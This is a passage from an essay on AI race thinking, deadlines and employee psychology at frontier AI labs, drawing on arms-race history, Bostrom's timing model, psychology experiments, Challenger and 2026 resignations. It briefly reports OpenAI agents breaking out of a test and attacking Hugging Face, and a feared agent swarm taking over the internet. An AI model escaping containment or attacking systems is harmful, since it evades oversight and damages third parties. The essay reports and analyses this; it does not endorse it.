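Belfield and Ruhl chose these cases as warnings, and they say that not all sprints for new weapons are mistaken. Two memorable errors can't show how often people imagine races. There is also evidence of the opposite error. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, draws on the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not been the main cause of its arms race with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter found that after the missile-gap scare, American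 forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were repeatedly too low. People who have just overestimated a rival may therefore go on to underestimate it. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official at an institute that favours strong nuclear forces, but that doesn't make Wohlstetter's figures wrong.

The comparison with AI companies fails because Anthropic's staff can use OpenAI's models every day, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could see the German project and RAND's analysts had to guess what was in Soviet silos. The rival certainly exists and is close behind, so nobody will discover that it gave up years ago. A company could still be wrong about how careless its rival is, or about how much being first is worth, but no spy photograph could settle these questions. That makes Rotblat's decision to leave harder to repeat, because the reason for joining may never clearly disappear.

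The payoffs of a nuclear race and an AI race also differ. A finished bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so the winner of a nuclear race controls what it has built, but the winner of an AI race might not. Many employees of AI developers also own shares in their companies, while the physicists at Los Alamos had no such financial stake in the bomb.

### China as the rival

The claim that China is racing to build AGI is the closest thing AI has to a missile gap. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government mentioned China more than 30 times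 and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

Other companies have drawn different conclusions from the same threat. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells those chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both may be sincere, but each company has concluded that beating China requires the policy that suits its own business or strategy, so the threat alone can't explain its conclusion.

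The evidence that China's government is racing to AGI is thin. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national effort would probably require. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also found that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

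A secret programme would look much the same from outside, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That makes China a serious competitor whatever its government intends, but it also suggests that racing ahead doesn't produce much of a lead.

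Even a real race with China would not give one American company a reason to beat another. If the danger is that an authoritarian state gets AGI first, it makes no difference whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, as long as one of them is ahead of China. The American companies could slow down together as much as their joint lead allowed. Their advances may also help China advance. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models to train their own.

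The claim could also be self-fulfilling. The White House said in the first line of its July 2025 AI plan that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is what we would expect in a stag hunt. When a country announces that it is racing, everyone else thinks it less likely to pace, and this weakens the people abroad who were hoping to pace with it.

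## How deadlines and high stakes narrow deliberation

People who think they are in a race usually also think they have a deadline. The closing-window argument, that we must act before it is too late, is easy to accept without asking what we would lose by waiting. At AI companies, the loss may be benefits to the world, a head start over a rival, or the time left for safety work.

### What is running out

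In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. "I feel the urgency personally," he says. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of each month of delay, which is a reason to build AI quickly.

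Another reason given for building quickly is that a rival is about to get there first. Musk's 2018 email about Google gave this reason, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom Axios quoted in September 2026 as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

A developer that is running out of time for safety work can get more by slowing down. In the same essay, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He concludes that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

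Amodei is open about feeling two conflicting kinds of urgency. His staff may find it harder to keep them apart. If a manager tells a team that humanity has two years to get this right, an alignment researcher may take that as a reason to hold back the next model, and an engineer may take it as a reason to finish the model quickly.

Amodei also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so using them to study the dangers felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

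This is a good reason for alignment researchers to prefer a pause now to a pause then. But governments could have used those three years to write laws and train inspectors, which takes time no matter which models exist. The same reasoning could also justify delaying a pause indefinitely, since next year's model will always be more informative than this year's.

### When waiting is worth it

Large stakes don't by themselves justify haste. Waiting is worthwhile when

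risk removed × value at stake > cost of waiting

Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion in damage, a month of tests would cut its chance from 3% to 2%, and a month's delay would cost the company $50 million. The tests are worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the company should wait. If the potential damage were $100 billion and the delay cost the same, the tests would be worth $1 billion, so higher stakes would make the case for waiting stronger.

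There are two exceptions, and both could apply to AI. Waiting may do more harm as the stakes rise, because if AI will bring enormous benefits, each month without them is a large loss. Or the delay may not remove any risk, for example if a reckless rival would use the month to take the lead. But these are claims about the effects of delay, and someone who says only that the stakes are too high to wait has made neither. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki drew the opposite conclusion from the stakes. As Axios reported, he wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person grasps how serious they are.

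### Future people and living people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two very different answers to how long to wait, depending on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live around the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies. Even on his lowest estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second that settlement is delayed, which looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

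Bostrom argued that the value of a long future is a reason to be careful. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices might delay technology by years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of one year loses a billionth of it. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. Safety therefore matters far more than speed for a utilitarian who counts future people.

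In the same paper, he conceded that the answer changes for someone who counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive, so someone who cares only about them has to weigh that risk against the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how the two risks balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and someone who stayed that healthy would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens our expected lives when

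(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to our lives, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People could also wait while safety improves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for various starting risks and rates of progress, where progress of 10% a year means that the risk shrinks by a tenth each year:

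| Risk at the start | Progress of 1% a year | Progress of 10% a year | Progress of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the starting risk is 20% and progress reduces it by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 points of risk. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die of other causes each year, and those people would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch and living for centuries. Waiting a year therefore also lowers the average person's chance of living for centuries by about 2 points. This nearly cancels the gain, so the best wait is short.

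If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, against a loss of only 1.25 points. Waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 19%. On these assumptions, it is then best to launch, with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's assumption about deaths makes short delays look too costly. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough that they will probably die decades from now. His formula for the best wait, in years, is

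ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]/*r*

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for progress of 10% a year), *m* is the yearly death rate now and *n* is the death rate after a successful launch. With the actual death rate, the wait of eight months becomes one of about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate in any fixed group of people rises as they age, but a more exact calculation would still give years and not months.

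Judging a gamble by average length of life also raises a moral problem. At a 97% risk of death, people would live 42 more years on average, slightly longer than the 40 they have now. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. By the same calculation, it would then be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

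Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, and he writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The best date also differs from person to person, because the old and the sick gain most from haste, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. His rough advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until AGI is possible, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it. During that pause, researchers could finally test the real system.

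The argument has already reached people at AI companies in a simpler form. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", and added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. The heading is much firmer than the paper, though Clark was reporting Bostrom's view and may not share it.

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that, for utilitarians, the size of humanity's potential future makes reducing existential risk more important than speeding up technology. Anyone who cites that future as a reason to hurry is ignoring this conclusion. The case for haste is strongest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, thinks the risk is fairly low and doesn't expect safety research to improve quickly.

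### Students in a hurry

People rarely do calculations like these in a hurry, and several experiments suggest that they think less well when short of time. In December 1970 Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to record a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a man left half dead by robbers, and others about careers for seminary students. An assistant told some students that they were late and should hurry, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man the researchers had placed in a doorway, who sat slumped, coughed twice and groaned.

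Stanford SPARQ, a research centre, reports that 63% of the unhurried students stopped to help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those in a hurry. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and some students hurried past a man in distress on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan.

These percentages come from only 40 students (5 out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10), and the middle group is so large because the researchers made an error in assigning students. The finding about the topic is also less certain than it sounds. About 53% of the students whose topic was the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others, and the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that these figures on balance suggested the parable had an effect.

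In a 1978 follow-up with 40 students at the University of Kansas, Batson and other colleagues varied both how late the students were and how much the experimenter seemed to need them. Hurry stopped students from helping mainly when they believed their appointment was important. This suggests that they were torn between two duties rather than indifferent. Their situation is also closer to that of someone at an AI company who hurries because the work seems vital. No large modern replication of either study appears to exist.

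Research on the need for closure is more relevant to bad decisions in meetings than research on whether people walk past a stranger. In a 1996 review, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster used the term for the wish to have a definite answer, whatever it is, rather than uncertainty. They argued that people with a strong need for closure "seize" on the first information they get and then "freeze" on the conclusion they draw from it. Time pressure strengthens this need, as do noise and tiredness.

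In experiments that Kruglanski and Tallie Freund published in 1983, people who had to judge quickly gave more weight to what they heard first, relied more on ethnic stereotypes, and kept their estimates closer to an arbitrary starting number. These effects were weaker when participants expected to have to justify their answers, so a company could reduce them by asking people to explain urgent decisions to someone outside the team.

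Deadlines also affect how groups treat dissent. In a 1991 field experiment, Kruglanski and Webster studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing a site for their work camp. A popular member of each group, secretly helping the researchers, argued for an unpopular site. The other scouts judged this member more harshly when the objection came close to the deadline than when it came early.

Later studies have often linked the need for closure to quick, firm judgements, but many of them used a questionnaire to measure it as a personality trait, so they can't show what a deadline does. The deadline experiments are older and fairly small. If their results hold at AI companies, people under deadline would seize first on what the company already believes, such as that a rival is reckless or only weeks behind. The deadline would make them less likely to revise those beliefs, though it wouldn't create them.

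### Organisations under threat

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that organisations react to threats much as individuals do, a pattern they called threat rigidity. Managers under threat consult fewer sources, simplify what they hear and rely on what they already know. They also move decisions to the top, tighten rules and pay more attention to efficiency. As a result, the organisation does more of what it already does. This works well if the threat is familiar, as when a fire crew follows its drill, and badly if the situation is new.

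"Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior", a 1981 paper by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, drew on earlier research to propose that groups under threat use less information and centralise control. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested this theory in 1985 with groups of business students running simulated companies. Groups that faced larger losses and tighter deadlines used less information, but they didn't centralise their decisions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the theory's prediction about information than for its prediction about control.

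A frontier developer is used to training bigger models, so if the theory is right, it would respond to a threatening rival by training them faster. Its managers might well believe they had considered the alternatives.

Some studies have found that time pressure does no harm or even helps. Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 paper examined eight microcomputer companies in the 1980s, when that industry was changing almost as fast as AI is now. The executives who decided fastest considered more alternatives and used more up-to-date information than slower ones, and their companies did better. The sample was small, and good management may explain both the speed and the success, but the study shows that a company can decide quickly without ignoring alternatives.

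Markus Baer and Greg Oldham found in 2006 that employees were most creative under moderate time pressure, but only among those who were open to new experiences and had support from the people around them. In 2002, Teresa Amabile and her colleagues published a study of more than 9,000 diary entries they had collected from 177 employees at seven American companies. People were generally less likely to think creatively on days when they felt very rushed. The exceptions were mostly people who could concentrate on one problem and believed that the urgency was real, as if they were "on a mission".

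Many people at AI companies probably believe that urgency helps them solve technical problems, and they may be right. Steven Karau and Janice Kelly suggested in 1992 that time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most important for the task. This helps when the group has the right task and the relevant facts are obvious, but it is dangerous when somebody needs to ask whether the group should be doing the task at all.

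### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA postpone the launch of Challenger. The overnight forecast was well below freezing, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also shown the worst leakage past the seals.

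NASA had already postponed this flight several times and planned 15 flights for 1986, up from nine in 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection to launching. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

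Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. At this meeting, he said, "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. The engineers could not, because nobody had properly tested the joints at such low temperatures. Uncertainty that would ordinarily have been a reason to wait therefore counted in favour of launching.

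They also had only a few hours to prepare their charts, which didn't compare damage with temperature across all the earlier flights. The commission later made that comparison and found O-ring damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data available before the Challenger launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. A delay would have cost NASA some money and caused some embarrassment, but that harm was much smaller than an 11% chance of losing the crew and the shuttle. Nobody at the meeting had this estimate, but someone might have produced it with more time.

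In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules, although she had begun her research expecting to find something like deliberate rule-breaking to keep to the schedule. Engineers had first seen damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, decided that the safety margin was large enough, and officially accepted the risk. They did the same when worse damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

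By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had helped approve the joints many times. When they objected on the eve of the launch, they were contradicting years of their own analysis, and NASA's managers asked for numbers, as they always did. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". In Vaughan's explanation, pressure to keep flying had for years influenced what people at NASA considered normal, so the schedule could contribute to the launch decision without anyone choosing that night to risk lives to meet it.

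Vaughan's account is more worrying than deliberate misconduct would be, because a manager who knowingly breaks a rule is aware that the rule exists. An AI company could drift similarly if it released a model with a known fault, nothing terrible happened, and its staff took this as evidence that the fault was acceptable in the next, more capable model.

Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. NASA often postponed launches, including Challenger's, so schedule pressure doesn't always override caution. NASA also had no rival about to launch a more dangerous shuttle. An AI company that thinks a rival is about to release a more dangerous system may face more pressure than Thiokol did, but it may also have a better reason not to wait.

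### Urgency talk at AI companies

In February 2025 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to staff working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, that "the final race to AGI is afoot". The Verge published the full memo in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Brin thought Google could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working about 60 hours a week, said people who did the bare minimum demoralised everyone else, and complained that nobody could wait 20 minutes for a bit of code to run.

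He also wrote that AGI would arrive when AI improved itself, and that how well Google's models wrote code therefore mattered most. He didn't discuss how the company would keep control of that process, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in the memo. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts", meaning that they too often refused or avoided requests. The Verge took this as a push to remove guardrails, though it might also have been a fair complaint about refusals that annoyed users without protecting anyone.

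Some of the memo's advice would probably improve decisions, such as Brin's request for many small experiments before large ones and his warning that working much more than 60 hours a week leads to burnout. His authority was unusual because he had a seat on the board but no formal role in running the company. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, notes that the memo didn't change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office. The memo is good evidence of what a very powerful person wanted staff to feel, but it doesn't show how they made decisions afterwards.

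Brin's message gets much of its urgency from the word "final." A company that loses an ordinary race can try again with its next product, but losing the final race would be permanent. People who believe they are in such a race can justify almost any sacrifice to avoid losing. The belief should also make them more careful, since a serious mistake would be permanent too.

*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity." This is a former employee's recollection of what unnamed people said, and it doesn't establish how many of them said it or what they thought they should do. In the software industry, "crunch" usually means long hours before a release, so the phrase sounds more like a call to work harder than to stop, but someone who wanted to slow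 down could have used it just as sincerely. Coxon also told WIRED that he didn't believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, which counts against the idea that urgency had already damaged its decisions.

Other employees have responded to the time pressure by asking for more time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. People who feel the urgency strongly can evidently still consider alternatives to hurrying, at least outside the meetings where their companies decide what to build.

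A race can also change what counts as a long delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable way to measure how far the delay might set Anthropic back against its rivals, but the safety benefit depends on how much work remains. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and by that estimate six weeks is very little. People who compare themselves with a rival every day may start to judge every delay by the size of their lead, and forget to ask whether it is long enough to make the model safe.

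No published study appears to have measured how people deliberate inside these companies. The claim that urgency makes their decisions worse is therefore an inference from research on seminary students, scouts, business students and rocket engineers. Researchers could test it more directly by comparing meetings just before a release with meetings in quieter months. They could record how many options people considered, when objections came up, and whether the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to go ahead or those who wanted to wait. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could collect some of this evidence if the company let them publish it.

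## How the arguments spread and persist among employees

Managers can't order engineers to have good ideas, and they often can't tell by watching whether an engineer is working. Gideon Kunda's ethnography *Engineering Culture* (1992) describes how one company dealt with these problems. Kunda spent about a year in the mid-1980s in an engineering division of a firm he called Tech, which most readers take to be the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation.

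Tech relied on what Kunda called normative control, which meant directing employees through shared beliefs, identity and commitment more than through orders and rules. New recruits attended workshops on the company's culture, managers gave talks about it, and everyone knew slogans such as "do what's right". Engineers had a lot of freedom in how they worked, and some worked until they burned out. One manager said you couldn't make engineers do anything, so the idea was for them to "have the religion and not know how they ever got it".

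The engineers knew well how they had got it. They made fun of the slogans and of the people whose job was to spread them. Kunda thought this irony let them hold part of themselves back from Tech, but they kept working hard, and the company could treat the jokes as proof of its openness. Tech directed most of its effort to spread the slogans at engineers and managers, and relied on ordinary supervision for clerical and temporary staff.

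An AI company has a far more powerful story to tell its staff than the minicomputer maker Kunda studied. But Kunda's account is hard to disprove, because it treats both enthusiasm and mockery as signs of control.

### Who joins and what they hear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write Claude's constitution, already understood Anthropic's mission when he joined the company. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He felt better about joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety.

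When many people like Carlsmith join the same company, they mostly meet others who already agree with them. Carlsmith discusses the complaint that Anthropic employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could produce groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He calls this a real concern, but he still joined.

According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, David Robinson was sceptical of both grand promises about AI and predictions of doom when he joined OpenAI in 2023. Three years later he could no longer be sure that the warnings of catastrophe were wrong. Josh Marshall, who wrote the piece, found him credible partly because he came from outside Silicon Valley, but remarked that it is hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. Robinson also watched OpenAI's models become much more capable in those years, so the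 evidence may have persuaded him. He came to take the danger seriously but disagreed with how OpenAI was handling it, and he resigned.

There is less evidence about what colleagues say to each other every day. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Jacob Coxon says many people in the industry talk of the "endgame" and "crunchtime". "Endgame" suggests that the important decisions have already been made and that it is too late to ask whether to take part. Nobody has published a count of how often people at these companies repeat or challenge the race arguments.

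### What they can't discuss

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. That summer Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

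Current employees also have reason to be careful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. After that, a colleague who wanted outside advice might well decide not to ask. The dismissals don't show that OpenAI was punishing dissent, since most companies would dismiss people for leaking secrets.

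Secrecy is not total, however. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms that require the company's approval only for writing about his work there. He can otherwise publish what he likes as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected social pressure and lack of time to limit what he wrote, and said he would treat serious limits as a strong reason to leave.

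These cases show that the restrictions exist, but their effect on what employees believe is an inference. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to know how carefully OpenAI tests its models can't just ask a friend who works there, because the friend would have to break a confidentiality agreement to answer properly. Each has to judge the other's company by its public statements, leaks and the opinions of their own colleagues. In those conditions, a belief that rivals are careless could last a long time, whether or not it was accurate.

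### What they would lose

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal at risk. Their shares may explain their loyalty, but the board had barely explained its decision, and many of the signatories probably thought it unjust, so it is unclear from the letter whether they acted out of financial interest or conviction.

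Experiments can separate the two better. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and assigned one student to each side. The students predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted much larger awards than their opponents, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading the evidence, the gap between their predictions shrank by more than half, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The bias seems to have affected how they read the evidence, and the bonus for accuracy didn't remove it.

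Carlsmith thought he was lucky to have formed and published his main views on AI before joining a company, and this experiment suggests he was right. The protection is only partial, though, because he will be an Anthropic employee when he reads all later evidence about Claude.

He also decided to accept shares, at least for now. When a reader objected, he agreed that a safety decision such as dropping out of the race could cost employees a lot of money, and that this could bias them. But he wanted the money for donations, his own security and his family. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they couldn't remember ever thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that there isn't one. The employee agreed,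 but thought that friends at work, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were much stronger sources of bias.

Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to one comment under the essay, Anthropic matches donations by relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their shares. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. If the company also pays its match in shares, charities will receive $20 million worth. If Anthropic's value then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. A generous employee therefore has an unselfish reason to want the company to do well, and may find that reason harder to distrust than greed.

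According to Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still had shares in OpenAI, which may have made leaving easier to afford. His case shows that an employee can put conscience before money, but it doesn't show how many colleagues with similar doubts stayed for the money.

### Why doubt is painful

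Zarkesh, who thought of himself as an altruist, described how hard it was to consider that his work might be harmful. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had the same difficulty while working as a university professor. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. Since he wasn't working for a frontier developer, this kind of motivated reasoning evidently doesn't depend on a company's culture or pay.

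Bengio calls what he felt cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The theory predicts that people often change the belief, especially if they chose the action freely. The evidence for this is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In a study published in 2024, researchers at 39 laboratories asked nearly 4,900 students to write essays. Students who argued for a university policy they disliked became more favourable to it than those who wrote about something neutral, but telling students they were free to refuse made no clear difference. Acting against one's views may well change them, then, though perhaps not for the reason Festinger gave. The result also may not apply to employees, since a career is a much larger commitment than an essay.

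In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August 2026, writes that many safety researchers he knows want to do right by the world but feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in "enormous harm". The replacement argument resolves this conflict by making staying the conscientious choice. That would explain why it appeals to them, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

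### What employees believe

No frontier developer appears to have published a survey of what its staff think about extinction, the speed of AI development or a pause. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey covered the whole field and took place before ChatGPT was released.

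The July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development gives a rough count of employees worried about speed, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports more than 1,100 signatures, not 1,300. Either number is large enough to show that the worry extends beyond a few people, but these companies employ many thousands. The letter doesn't show what the rest believe, since they may not have signed because they disagreed, were afraid or weren't interested.

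In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that among AI developers' staff "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He was giving a personal view and offered no figures. If he is right, senior people may be more concerned because they see more of what the models can do. Another possibility is that the companies' founders and early recruits were already worried when they arrived and later became the senior staff.

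People who follow OpenAI closely have guessed in online discussions that most of its staff don't take their leaders' warnings about extinction seriously. Coxon's account partly supports this. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understand them well. OpenAI has also grown so fast that, as Bot Mutiny notes, Robinson counted himself among its longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Most of his colleagues must have arrived after ChatGPT made the company famous. Many people take a job because it is interesting and well paid, and they seldom settle deep disagreements about the future with their coworkers.

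If Marks is right that the people who fear AI are concentrated near the top of a company, that would limit how much the race arguments can explain. An engineer who thinks extinction is far-fetched needs no special reason to build AI, just as an engineer at Tech needed none to build a computer. The arguments would matter mainly to the people who are afraid, many of whom would have the most say over what the company does. Kunda likewise found that Tech aimed its culture at the people whose commitment it most needed. A company could test this explanation with an anonymous survey that asked staff how likely they think catastrophe is, whether they would support a pause, and what keeps them in the job. If the race arguments keep frightened people in their jobs, staff who expect catastrophe should cite those arguments far more often than other staff do.

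### Four departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February. In a public letter he warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, but he gave no example that an outsider could check.

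Coxon was more specific about what his colleagues believed, telling Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. As in his interview with WIRED, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though he feared that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. His remark about paranoia is the most direct support from a former employee, apart from Zarkesh, for the idea that fear of rivals can exceed the evidence, but it is heavily hedged and he spent only four months at the company. He is more believable because he admitted he had seen no compromise on safety, which weakened his own case.

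Benton thinks competition makes every frontier developer invest too little in safety. He accepts that Anthropic has had no incident as bad as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but attributes this partly to luck. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to work on outside checks of the kind he recommends. The job gives him an interest in promoting them, though he presumably chose it because he already believed in them.

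David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), objected to how the company works. He told the US public radio network NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In his resignation essay, he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing products and fixing problems as they appeared, but that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow with the technology. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

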